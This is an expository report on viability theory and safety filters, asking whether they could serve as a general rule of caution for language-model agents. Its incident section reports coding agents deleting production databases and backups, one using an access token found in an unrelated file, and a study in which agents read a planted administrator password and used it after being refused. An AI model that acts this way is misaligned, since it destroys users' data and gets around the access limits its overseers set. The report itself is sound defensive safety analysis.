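# Viability as a general rule of caution for capable AI agents

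## Safe now and able to stay safe

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies systems which must keep within limits, such as a body that has to hold its temperature or a robot that must not hit anything. A state is viable if some course of action from it keeps the system within its limits from then on. A system can be within its limits now even though no course of action still open to it will keep it there. Control engineers use this idea to design machines, and since 2025 researchers have tried it on agents made from language models, programs that write text and can also run commands or change files. Could "never leave the region from which you can stay safe" serve as a general rule of caution for such agents, whatever job they are doing? Answering that requires a few terms, most of them from control engineering.

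### Origins

The idea of viability came from biology. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, trace it to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who pictured an organism's physiological limits as a boundary around the conditions in which it is alive. The quantities that must stay within these limits are its "essential variables". Di Paolo (2006), in a university lecture, lists body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake among them, and counts behaviour as adaptive if it helps keep them within viable limits.

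The mathematics is mostly the work of Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, trace it to a 1976 attempt to put into symbols the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. "Chance" became a rule that allows a system several possible futures from the same state, and "necessity" became the requirement that the state never leave a given set. Aubin's book *Viability Theory* appeared in 1991, and the 2011 volume serves as its second edition. Ashby had drawn a boundary, and Aubin worked out which states inside it have at least one possible future that stays inside it. Viability theory starts with a property, here staying within the limits for ever, and looks for all the starting states from which the system can have it, whereas the usual approach is to pick a starting state and find out what happens next.

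### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car drives down a straight lane that ends at a wall. It cannot leave the lane, and its brakes slow it by at most 8 m/s².

The *state* of a system is the information about it now that is needed to predict what it will do under a given course of action. For this car, the state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. An *action* is what the agent can choose at a given moment, in this case how hard to brake or accelerate. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "hold the present speed" or "brake as hard as possible". The *failure set* contains the states that the agent must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d below zero, so touching the wall at d = 0 does not count as failure.

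A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s² that comes to 400/16, or 25 metres.

When the car is 15 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s, it has not hit anything, so a detector that looked only for collisions would not raise an alarm. But even if the driver brakes fully from this instant, which is the best available policy, the car still reaches the wall about 0.9 seconds later at nearly 13 m/s.

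The *constraint set* is the set of all states outside the failure set. It includes the doomed car, because being in the set only means being safe now. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safety methods for robots, gives the example of a drone that has not yet collided but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. For organisms, McShaffrey and Beer distinguish dying, a process that happens within the limits of life, from death, the moment the organism crosses them.

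This is why a rule that covers only the next step does not work. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent can obey "do not enter the failure set on the next step" repeatedly until it reaches a step where no action obeys it, because of a mistake it made earlier.

### The viability kernel

Let time run in steps, and write xₜ for the state at step t, uₜ for the action taken there, and f for the dynamics, so that xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Let F be the failure set. The *viability kernel* K is then

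K = { x₀ : there are actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … such that xₜ is outside F for every t ≥ 0 }.

K is the set of states from which at least one course of action avoids failure for ever. A state can be in K even if the agent will not take that course. For the car, K consists of the states with d ≥ v²/2a. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, a quarter of what it needs at 20 m/s. At 15 metres from the wall, it is viable at speeds up to about 15.5 m/s.

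*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the kernel for a model car on a race track, whose state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The viable positions shrink inward from the edges of the track as speed rises, for the same reason as in the lane. Unlike in the lane, the constraint set includes a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, so parking counts as failure, and a state is viable only if the car can keep driving within the track's boundaries indefinitely. Being viable therefore doesn't always mean being able to stop, although it does in the lane with the wall.

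A robot can fail without colliding with anything. Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, mention a legged robot that has to keep its balance and a spy robot that has to stay out of a patrol's sight. When collision is the only failure, roboticists call the states outside the kernel "inevitable collision states". Bouguerra and colleagues want robots to treat every other constraint the same way, avoiding both the forbidden states and all states that inevitably lead to them.

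Massiani and colleagues note that once an agent leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time whatever it does. For the car, that time is under a second. But the definition sets no limit on it, and an agent might keep working in the constraint set for months after its failure has become inevitable.

Papers define the word "safe" differently. Hsu and colleagues call the viability kernel the maximal safe set. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call every state outside the failure set safe, so the car at 15 metres is safe by their definition but not viable. The two definitions disagree about the states that matter most, so it helps to use separate names for the constraint set and the kernel.

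### Two sets that resemble the kernel

The *invariance kernel* is the set of states from which the agent stays out of the failure set whatever it does. Its definition replaces "there are actions" in the definition above with "for all actions". For the car with a working engine this set is empty, since a driver who keeps accelerating will reach the wall from any distance. A parked car with its engine removed is in the invariance kernel. The same is true of a software agent that can read a database but has no means of writing to it, if the failure is destroying the database. Invariance doesn't depend on the agent choosing well, but it usually means the agent can do very little. Viability requires only that the agent still have a way to avoid harm, even if it could also cause harm. According to Aubin and colleagues, the two sets coincide when each state has exactly one possible future, so that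 the agent has no choices to make.

Viability is also easy to confuse with the ability to reach a goal. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, a 2017 paper on the management of environmental systems, compares the viability kernel with the *capture basin* of a target, which is the set of states from which the system can reach that target. A car standing 30 metres from the wall with an empty tank is viable but can't reach a target anywhere else. If the wall is thin and the target is behind it, a car may be able to reach the target by driving through the wall. *The method of characteristics revisited* defines a narrower set, the viable-capture basin, which contains the states from which the system can reach the target before it leaves the constraint set.

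That narrower set is useful in practice. If the target is every state in which the car is stopped short of the wall, then any state from which the car can reach the target without crashing is viable, because a stopped car can stay stopped. Finding a safe stop and a clear path to it is therefore enough to prove viability, without examining the endless future after the stop. The method fails for the car on the race track, which isn't allowed to stop, and for an aircraft, which would fall if it did. Bouguerra and colleagues report that engineers have used circling manoeuvres in such cases.

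### Why viable actions are enough

A *viable action* leads from a state in the kernel to another state in the kernel. Suppose the car's controller acts every half second and the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Holding that speed is not viable, because after half a second the car would be 20 metres from the wall and need 25 metres to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², half of what the brakes can do, is barely viable, because the car would be 20.5 metres from the wall at 18 m/s and need 20.25 metres to stop. Full braking is viable by a wider margin.

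An agent that starts in the kernel and takes only viable actions never fails. The proof is an induction and rests on two facts.

1. No state in K is in the failure set. The definition covers t = 0 along with every later step.
2. Every state in K has at least one viable action. If x₀ is in K, some sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, … avoids failure for ever. After u₀ the agent is at x₁, and the rest of the sequence, u₁, u₂, …, avoids failure for ever from there. So x₁ is in K, and u₀ was a viable action.

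The agent starts with x₀ in K. If xₜ is in K, then by the second fact, the agent has at least one viable action, and if it takes one, xₜ₊₁ is also in K. So every state it visits is in K, and by the first fact, none is in the failure set.

This argument does not depend on the agent's goal. A driver who wants to ram the wall but can choose only viable actions will never hit it. The rule is also no stricter than necessary. An action that is not viable leads to a state from which every course of action ends in failure, so an agent that never fails must have taken only viable actions.

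The same induction works for any smaller set that lies outside the failure set, provided every state in it has an action leading back into it. Control engineers call a set with the second property control-invariant (this differs from the invariance kernel, which concerns all actions). *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) states that the kernel is the largest such set within the constraints, and that each smaller one approximates it from below. An agent can therefore rely on an inner approximation, an estimate of the kernel that contains only viable states but perhaps not all of them. How useful the approximation is depends on its size. Hsu and colleagues observe that in a static environment, the collision-free states in which a robot stands still already form a control-invariant set, and that a robot confined to this set stays safe by never moving.

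The induction assumes that the agent starts in the kernel, observes its state and knows the dynamics, and that the failure set contains the failures that matter. Hsu and colleagues relax the assumption about dynamics by adding a disturbance, such as wind or a worn motor, and requiring that an action keep the agent in the kernel under every disturbance within stated bounds. If rain can reduce the car's braking to anything between 5 and 8 m/s², the car may need 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so at 30 metres it no longer counts as viable. The induction still holds if the bounds are right.

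A policy can't be guaranteed never to fail when the noise is unbounded, because a sufficiently unlucky run will make any policy fail. For this case, Eisele and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a state is viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits the risk of failure over those T steps but doesn't rule it out.

### Safety filters

Nobody has to build the rule into the agent itself. A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the ones that would take it out of the kernel. Hsu and colleagues show that a wide range of engineering methods share the same three parts:

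- a *monitor*, which checks whether the agent could still be kept safe after the proposed action;
- a *fallback policy*, the behaviour that would keep it safe;
- a *switching rule*, which lets the action through if the monitor accepts it and otherwise substitutes the fallback policy's action. (The general term is "intervention scheme", since some filters adjust an action instead of replacing it.)

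For the car, the monitor compares the distance left after the next half second with the stopping distance, and the fallback policy is full braking. Suppose the driver's policy is to hold the car's current speed, starting 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The filter rejects that and brakes, which leaves 21 metres at 16 m/s. It does the same twice more, which leaves 9 metres at 8 m/s. Holding speed is now acceptable for one half second, because it leaves 5 metres and the car needs 4 to stop. Two more interventions bring the car to rest one metre from the wall.

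The run also shows a weakness of plain switching, which turns the brakes on, off and on again. Wang and colleagues warn of such chatter wherever an agent keeps pushing towards the edge of the kernel. Eisele and colleagues use a filter that looks for the viable action closest to the proposed one. At 30 metres, that would mean braking at about 3.8 m/s² instead of 8. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that monitors the room a vehicle would have left if it started braking now, and mixes the vehicle's own command with a braking command when that room falls below a threshold.

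Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter of this form keeps the system safe under any task policy, provided the fallback policy passes the monitor's check at the start. The reasoning is again inductive. Each action the filter allows leaves the fallback policy able to take over at the next step, though the filter may never use it.

The filter also does not need the whole kernel. In one of their examples, a robot is in a building it has not mapped. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it knows to be free, so the robot stays safe without knowing what lies beyond.

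A filter is *least restrictive* if it overrides an action only when that action would take the agent out of the viability kernel. Such a filter allows every action that leaves the agent able to stay safe, and Hsu and colleagues show that the agent can still achieve the best performance compatible with safety. Most filters are more restrictive. If the car's fallback brakes more gently, at 4 m/s², the filter will require 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s where 25 would be enough. The car is just as safe, but it has to start slowing down much earlier. Hsu and colleagues concede that no one can compute the least restrictive filter for most robots of practical interest, so designers accept a more restrictive one that they can build.

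*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) extends the scheme's three parts from physical machines to language-model agents. It notes that existing guardrails for these models typically supply only the monitor: they detect a dangerous action but don't specify what the agent should do instead.

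## The case for viability as a general rule

The case for a general rule of caution rests on five premises about agents and the world they act in. It can't rest on the physics of cars, because the rule has to work for an agent that cleans up servers one day and books flights the next. The premises are easier to follow with a real accident in mind.

### A deleted database

On the night of 26 February 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev (2026) describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He ran the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of the ones it manages in a "state file". That night he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website onto the same setup. The agent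 had advised him to keep the two projects apart, but he combined them to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of any existing resources. When the agent ran it, it began to create everything afresh. Grigorev noticed and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them with Amazon's command-line tool.
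3. Meanwhile he copied over his old Terraform folder, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that deleting through Terraform would be cleaner, and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. The database went, and so did its automated snapshots.

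Amazon's support staff found one more snapshot, which Grigorev could not see from his account, and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake had only created duplicates.

Let the failure set be the states in which the course data is gone for good. The agent had valid access for every command it ran, including `terraform destroy`, the one Grigorev could not undo. Until that command ran, the situation was viable, even after the agent had swapped the state files, because the agent could still have stopped with nothing lost. A filter that used the exact viability kernel would have allowed the swap and blocked the destroy command. A filter that read only the command's text could not have done this reliably, because the same command would have been harmless before the swap.

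A more cautious filter would have intervened earlier. If its designers could not predict what a Terraform command would delete, they could use an inner approximation that excludes every state in which the agent's state file lists production resources. That filter would have blocked the swap and hindered the agent's task little, because the agent needed to read the old file for the comparison but not to install it.

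The data was technically never permanently lost, since Amazon still had a copy. But designers can build a filter around only the recovery routes they know about, and Grigorev didn't know about this one.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare this case with two others. In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database during a declared code freeze. In April 2026 an agent working for the company PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. In all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data was restored from a layer it could not reach. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 incidents with coding agents, rates 326 of them as high or critical in severity and finds data loss in 31.1%. People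 are more likely to report bad failures than trivial ones, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail, but they do suggest that Grigorev's accident was not an isolated case.

### The argument

1. Designers can describe the harms that matter as a set of states to avoid.
2. From the state in which the agent starts, some policy avoids those states for ever, usually because the agent can stop safely.
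3. Designers can find the viability kernel, or an inner approximation of it.
4. The agent affects the world only through actions that the filter checks, and the world behaves as the filter's model predicts.
5. Enough useful work remains possible inside the kernel or its approximation.

If the first four conditions hold, the induction showing that the car never hits the wall applies to any agent, whatever its goal, and the harms never happen. The fifth condition makes the rule's drawbacks acceptable.

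Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, make much of this case for AI systems that deal with people. They distinguish a person's values, which the system should serve as well as it can, from the person's critical needs, which it must never violate. In the mathematics, values become the objective and needs become hard constraints. Safety is then the continued satisfaction of those needs at all times, and the set of safe starting points is

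Ω* = { z₀ : there is an AI policy such that, under every allowable human policy, zₜ is outside F for every t ≥ 0 }.

Here z is the AI system's internal picture of the situation, and F contains the pictures in which it judges that a critical need may have been violated. This is the viability kernel again, but the uncertainty comes from a person's behaviour instead of rain on a car's brakes. The designers choose which behaviour counts as "allowable". They can plan for anything a person could possibly do, or rule out some behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful.

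Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the guarantee for safety filters also holds in this setting, provided the person behaves within the allowed bounds. The proof applies to the system's model of the world, so the guarantee protects people only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### Why the rule appeals

A viability rule can restrict an agent even when nobody knows what the agent wants, which is a large advantage with language models because their goals are hard to establish. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, considers games in which a player can fail permanently, for example by going bankrupt. Which strategies are certain to avoid failure depends on the available actions, their consequences, what the players know and what counts as failure, but not on the payoffs. *From Refusal to Recovery* applies the same independence in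 practice, using a single guardrail to protect several language models without access to their weights (the numbers set by training).

The rule also fits how agents cause harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* argues that the safety of agents is "fundamentally a sequential decision problem", meaning that harm comes from a series of actions and their effects on the world. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot how to heat some food. The reply "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. The safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start. A classifier that judges each output by its content has no basis for flagging "Take a bowl".

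Permission checks have a similar gap. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that an agent can stay "fully authorized" and still become unsafe. One transfer of $4,800 is ordinary, but five in a row to the same destination can be fraud if the money was split to keep each payment below a regulatory threshold. A system that checks each request separately will approve all five. A viability rule can catch the pattern if the state includes the transfers already made. Marín and Chaudhary build a governance framework on Aubin's theory but have not yet tested it empirically.

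The rule can forbid a step that does no immediate damage. For example, an agent that deletes the last backup of a healthy database loses no data. But if the designers allow for disk faults, the deletion is not viable, because one fault before the next backup would destroy all the data. Checking only whether the data still exists after each step would not reveal the problem until the disk failed.

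An agent also needs something safe to do once a monitor has raised an alarm. Most guardrails for language models refuse, which is safe only where doing nothing is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* gives the example of an agent that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car already heading for an obstacle. A safety filter has a fallback policy for such cases. For Grigorev's agent, the fallback could have been simply to halt and ask him. Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's database host, Railway, observes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that agents seldom do this by themselves, and that after a mistake they tend to keep going and sometimes make it worse.

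Bajcsy and Fisac expect the method to improve as models do. A better language model can recognise more hazards and simulate more of the ways a person might respond, both of which help build the filter. They concede that learned components will probably give only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which means rare catastrophes could still happen.

### What would count against each premise

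Bajcsy and Fisac include physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm in the failure set. They propose to fill the set from designers' rules, the common sense that models pick up in training, feedback from individual users and inferences from how those users behave. The premise that designers can describe the harms that matter would be refuted if people kept agreeing afterwards that an agent had done new kinds of serious damage without entering any state in the set. A single forgotten harm would not refute it, because designers could add that harm. Harms that the agent cannot detect would also refute the premise. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that makes a racist remark and cannot know how it affected the user.

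The premise that a safe policy exists would fail for jobs in which every option, including stopping, leads to harm. An agent that halts halfway through restructuring a database may leave it unusable. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assumes that a safe stop is always available. Kirk's result implies that changing the agent's rewards cannot create a safe strategy where none exists, so somebody has to change the environment.

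Somebody can often change a system so that a destructive action becomes recoverable. When the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request to Railway, the company's API deleted the volume immediately, with no undo, although the same action in the dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. The owner can therefore still recover the data after such a request.

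Kaya and colleagues measured how much such design choices matter by running small language models on nine database systems, with hazards planted in the tasks. With default settings, permanent loss of protected data ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The gap is partly due to the test setup, which removed a log that MySQL normally keeps. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy. In a separate test of four systems without language models, the minimum backups that the vendors recommend were enough to undo every loss of protected rows.

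Designers may not be able to find the kernel. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that once a language model can use tools and external memory, no general procedure can decide, certify or enforce its safety after the fact. The argument belongs to a family of results in computability theory, which show that no program can correctly answer certain questions about every other program. That rules out an exact test for all agents and all tools, but it still allows an inner approximation, because a filter can reject every action that it cannot show to be viable. The case for viability would be damaged if, for the jobs people want done, every approximation anyone could compute were either wrong about some states or too small to work in.

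Premise 4 combines two claims that could fail separately. One is that the agent has no way around the filter. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave agents restricted accounts. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. A filter that checked every command would still have checked these ones. An agent that acted through an unmonitored channel or altered the filter itself would be stronger evidence against this claim. Bajcsy and Fisac require that no unauthorised party can remove or change the safety mechanism.

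The other claim is that the filter's model predicts what actions do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studies 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and finds that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command does to the filesystem. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project the agent was working on. A purpose-built filter might do better than a user glancing at a command. But if filters made similar mistakes about ordinary commands, the guarantee would be worth little, because the induction holds only if the model's predictions are correct.

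Evaluators can measure the effect on useful work by comparing the share of tasks that an agent completes with and without the filter, and by tracking the filter's over-refusal, which is the share of safe actions that it forbids. A large loss of useful work would count against the premise if it persisted as the approximations improved, because the constraint itself would be the cause. Bajcsy and Fisac note that avoiding failure is not enough on its own, since people could achieve that by never turning the system on. Grigorev took a partial step in that direction when he stopped letting his agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and carries out the deletions himself.

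## How the viability kernel is computed

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find its viability kernel exactly. It starts with the constraint set and deletes every state from which no action leads to a state still in the set. Some of the remaining states relied on the ones it has just deleted, so it makes another pass, and it continues until a pass deletes nothing. With K₀ as the constraint set, each pass computes

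Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : f(x, u) is in Kₙ for at least one action u }.

The states that survive every pass form the kernel.

### A cart on a short track

Suppose a cart is d cells from a wall, with d between 0 and 9, and moves towards the wall at a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. On each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves at its new speed. It fails if d drops below 0. The constraint set has 40 states, one for each combination of distance and speed.

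On the first pass, a cart at speed 3 can slow to 2 at best, so it needs at least 2 cells ahead of it. At speed 2 it needs at least 1 cell, and at lower speeds it can stop at once. This pass deletes three states.

The first pass keeps the state in which the cart is 2 cells from the wall at speed 3, because the cart can brake to speed 2 and end its move at the wall without going through. But the first pass deletes the state in which the cart is at the wall at speed 2, so the second pass deletes the earlier state too. A cart at speed 3 must now be at least 3 cells from the wall. The third pass deletes nothing.

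| Speed | Least distance at the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The kernel consists of the states where d ≥ v(v−1)/2, which are 36 of the 40. The right-hand side is the cart's stopping distance, (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1, and corresponds to v²/2a for the car.

Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues note in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* that the set left after n passes contains the states from which the system can avoid failure for n steps. The cart at 2 cells and speed 3 can avoid failure for one step but not for two.

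Mathematicians call the final set a greatest fixed point. It is a fixed point because another pass leaves it unchanged, and it is the greatest because it contains every control-invariant set within the constraints. Every state in a control-invariant set has an action that leads back into the set, so a pass could delete one of these states only if an earlier pass had already deleted another. No pass can be the first to delete one, so the whole set survives.

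Every pass except the last deletes at least one state, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of states. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) includes a lemma about this fixed point, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and runs the method on systems that involve chance. In those systems, an action counts as viable only if every outcome with a probability above zero stays in the set. This rule is so severe that if the cart's brakes had a one-in-a-million chance of doing nothing on each step, only the states in which the cart is already standing still would be viable.

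### Errors on the safe side and on the dangerous side

Stopping the cart computation after the first pass gives an *outer approximation*, a set that contains the whole kernel and possibly some doomed states. Here the doomed state is the one at 2 cells and speed 3. A filter that uses this set will let a cart 5 cells away hold speed 3, which takes the cart to that state. The filter then correctly rejects every action, but it is too late to save the cart.

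An inner approximation errs in the other direction, so the cart may have to slow down earlier than necessary, but the filter never treats a doomed state as viable. This is why Maidens and colleagues use an underestimate whenever they can't compute a set exactly.

Even an estimate that contains only viable states can leave the filter with no action to allow. For example, an estimate might include all of the cart's kernel except the state at 1 cell and speed 2. It would still include the state at 3 cells and speed 3, but the only viable action from there leads to the missing state, so the filter would block every action. Massiani and colleagues warn that a subset of the kernel may fail to be control-invariant in this way. Running the deletion passes on the estimate fixes the problem, in this case by also deleting the state at 3 cells and speed 3.

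### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A real car's distance and speed vary continuously, so no computer can list its states. Engineers instead compute a number for each state with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They start from a margin ℓ(x) that is negative in the failure set and zero or more outside it, such as the distance to the wall. The *safety value* of a state is the best achievable value of the smallest future margin:

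V(x) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(xₜ) ).

For the car in the lane, the best policy is full braking, and the smallest margin is the distance left when the car stops. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres from the wall, V = 30 − 25 = 5. At 15 metres, V = −10, because the car would need another 10 metres. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero.

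The value satisfies an equation that resembles the deletion rule:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The safety value V of a state is the smaller of its present safety margin and the highest V among the states it can reach next. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) explain in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that V supplies both main parts of a safety filter. The monitor checks the sign of V, and the fallback policy picks the action whose next state has the highest V.

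If wind or an opponent can disturb the system, the computation becomes a game in which the controller maximizes the smallest margin and the disturbance minimizes it. In continuous time, the equation for V becomes a partial differential equation combined with an inequality. Standard software solves this on a grid, working backwards from a chosen time horizon. A finite horizon only rules out failures before it ends.

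### Grids and the cost of dimension

Patrick Saint-Pierre, one of Aubin's co-authors, published a grid algorithm in 1994 that finds the kernel directly. Bouguerra and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Replace continuous time with short steps, and estimate each next state from the present rate of change.
2. Cover the constraint set with a grid of points.
3. The next state will usually fall between grid points, so count every point within one grid spacing of it as a possible next state.
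4. Run the deletion passes on the grid points.

The computed kernel converges to the true one as the time steps and grid spacing shrink to zero, but at any fixed spacing it may contain states from which the system cannot avoid leaving the constraint set. For example, if grid points are one metre apart, a car whose next position is 40 centimetres beyond a wall is treated as being at the wall. The algorithm also doesn't detect when a system leaves the constraint set and returns between two time steps. Bouguerra and colleagues built a conservative version that, among other things, checks the path between steps. They used its kernels to steer a simulated robot through seven scenarios without violating a constraint.

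Maidens and colleagues account for motion between time steps by first shrinking the constraint set, removing every state closer to its edge than the system could travel in one step. For a car that can't exceed 20 m/s, half-second steps remove every state within 10 metres of the edge, while steps of a hundredth of a second remove only those within 20 centimetres. The resulting estimate errs on the side of safety, and tightening it requires shorter steps and therefore more computation.

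The larger problem is the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million cells. One with ten needs 10²⁰, which would take up a hundred million terabytes at one byte per cell. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Grids are practical for up to three or four variables according to Maidens and colleagues, and typically for fewer than six according to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026).

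The curse of dimensionality applies to software too, even though its states are digital. If an agent's state consisted of 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 100 files exists, it would have about 10³⁰ possible states. The deletion method would eventually finish, but it would take too long to be practical.

For linear systems, Maidens and colleagues avoid using a grid by storing whole sets as ellipsoids or similar shapes and computing which states can reach them. They handled a 20-variable model of heat conduction this way. Their three algorithms require linear dynamics and constraint sets without dents or holes, which rules out most of the problems in this report.

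Splitting a system into smaller parts can produce an outer approximation of the kernel. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, give a small counterexample. Two quantities must both stay between −1 and 1, and both are at 1 and drifting upwards. A single control u, between −1 and 1, acts on them in opposite directions. The first quantity can stay within its limit only if u = −1, and the second only if u = +1. Each is viable by itself, but no value of u keeps both within their limits. Kaynama and Oishi show that splitting gives the exact kernel if the parts have separate controls and constraints and don't affect each other.

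### Learning the safety value

A neural network can store an approximate safety value for a system with many variables without using a grid. One way to train it is to use the equation for V as an update rule, called a *backup*. Each update computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimates, then adjusts the network towards the result.

The plain equation is a poor update rule because it has more than one solution. For example, a car without an engine, parked 5 metres from the wall, has a true value of 5, but its equation is V = min{5, V}, which holds for every V up to 5. If the network starts with an estimate of −3, every update returns −3. The deletion method avoids this problem because it starts with every state in the constraint set and only removes states, whereas a network starts with arbitrary values, many of them too low.

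Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, addressed the problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *discounted safety backup* is

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

With γ = 0.9, the parked car's estimate goes from −3 to −2.2, then to −1.48, and approaches 5. Its error shrinks by a tenth each time. The update is a *contraction*, which means it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

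But discounting can raise the value and never lowers it, because the backup mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst future margin. Even if training worked perfectly, the states with a discounted value of at least zero would form an outer approximation of the viability kernel.

The error can be large when failure is far off. Suppose an agent will certainly fail in N steps, with a margin of +1 until then and −1 at failure. Its true value is −1 throughout, but its discounted value is 1 − 2γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive when failure is 69 or more steps away, so the filter would classify the state as safe even though failure is certain. This is a concern when using the method on agents whose mistakes take a long time to surface.

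The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that this creates a conflict, because contraction needs γ below 1 and accuracy needs it close to 1. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps and takes the worst margin along the way. The longer the look-ahead, the less likely the method is to use the network's own estimate for the last state. Separate parameters then control contraction and the length of the look-ahead, which averages about 100 steps in their main setting. They learned a safety value for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, and it located the boundary of safety more accurately than the one-step method. The value shows where one given walking policy stays safe, which may be only part of the kernel.

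El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead multiply each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time, so discounting never changes the margin's sign. In the example above, a failure 69 steps away would count as about −0.5, and the state would still be correctly classified as unsafe. Over an infinite horizon, however, all viable states have a value of exactly zero, and a state bound to fail in 690 steps has a value of about −0.001, so a neural network could easily get the sign wrong.

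In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtain a contraction without a discount. They divide the time horizon into slices and solve them one at a time, starting from the last, so each slice's update relies partly on a later slice that training has already fixed. Their discrete solution converges to the true value as the steps shrink. They train on the lower of two estimates for each state to reduce the risk of calling unsafe states safe.

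Similar backups can track how often each state appears in an agent's data, or estimate from the agent's logs whether it can still be stopped safely.

### Penalties for failure

Many engineers train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which it learns to maximise its total reward, and subtract a penalty p if it fails. They never compute a safety value. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can replace an explicit safety constraint exactly, provided that an agent outside the kernel must fail within a fixed time T. Some finite penalty p* then exists such that, for every larger penalty, the optimal policy never leaves the kernel and earns the highest return that any safe policy could. They call the value function of such a problem a *safe value function*. With a smaller penalty, a large enough reward might make failure worthwhile.

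The argument compares what the agent can earn on each side of the boundary. Let R be the highest reward per step outside the kernel, and assume it is not negative. A doomed agent collects at most R per step for T steps and then pays the penalty, so its discounted return is at most

R (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − p γᵀ.

Raising p can lower this bound as far as the designer likes without changing the return of a policy that never fails. Once the bound is far enough below the value of every viable state, leaving the kernel is never optimal, and the designer doesn't need to know where the kernel is to achieve this.

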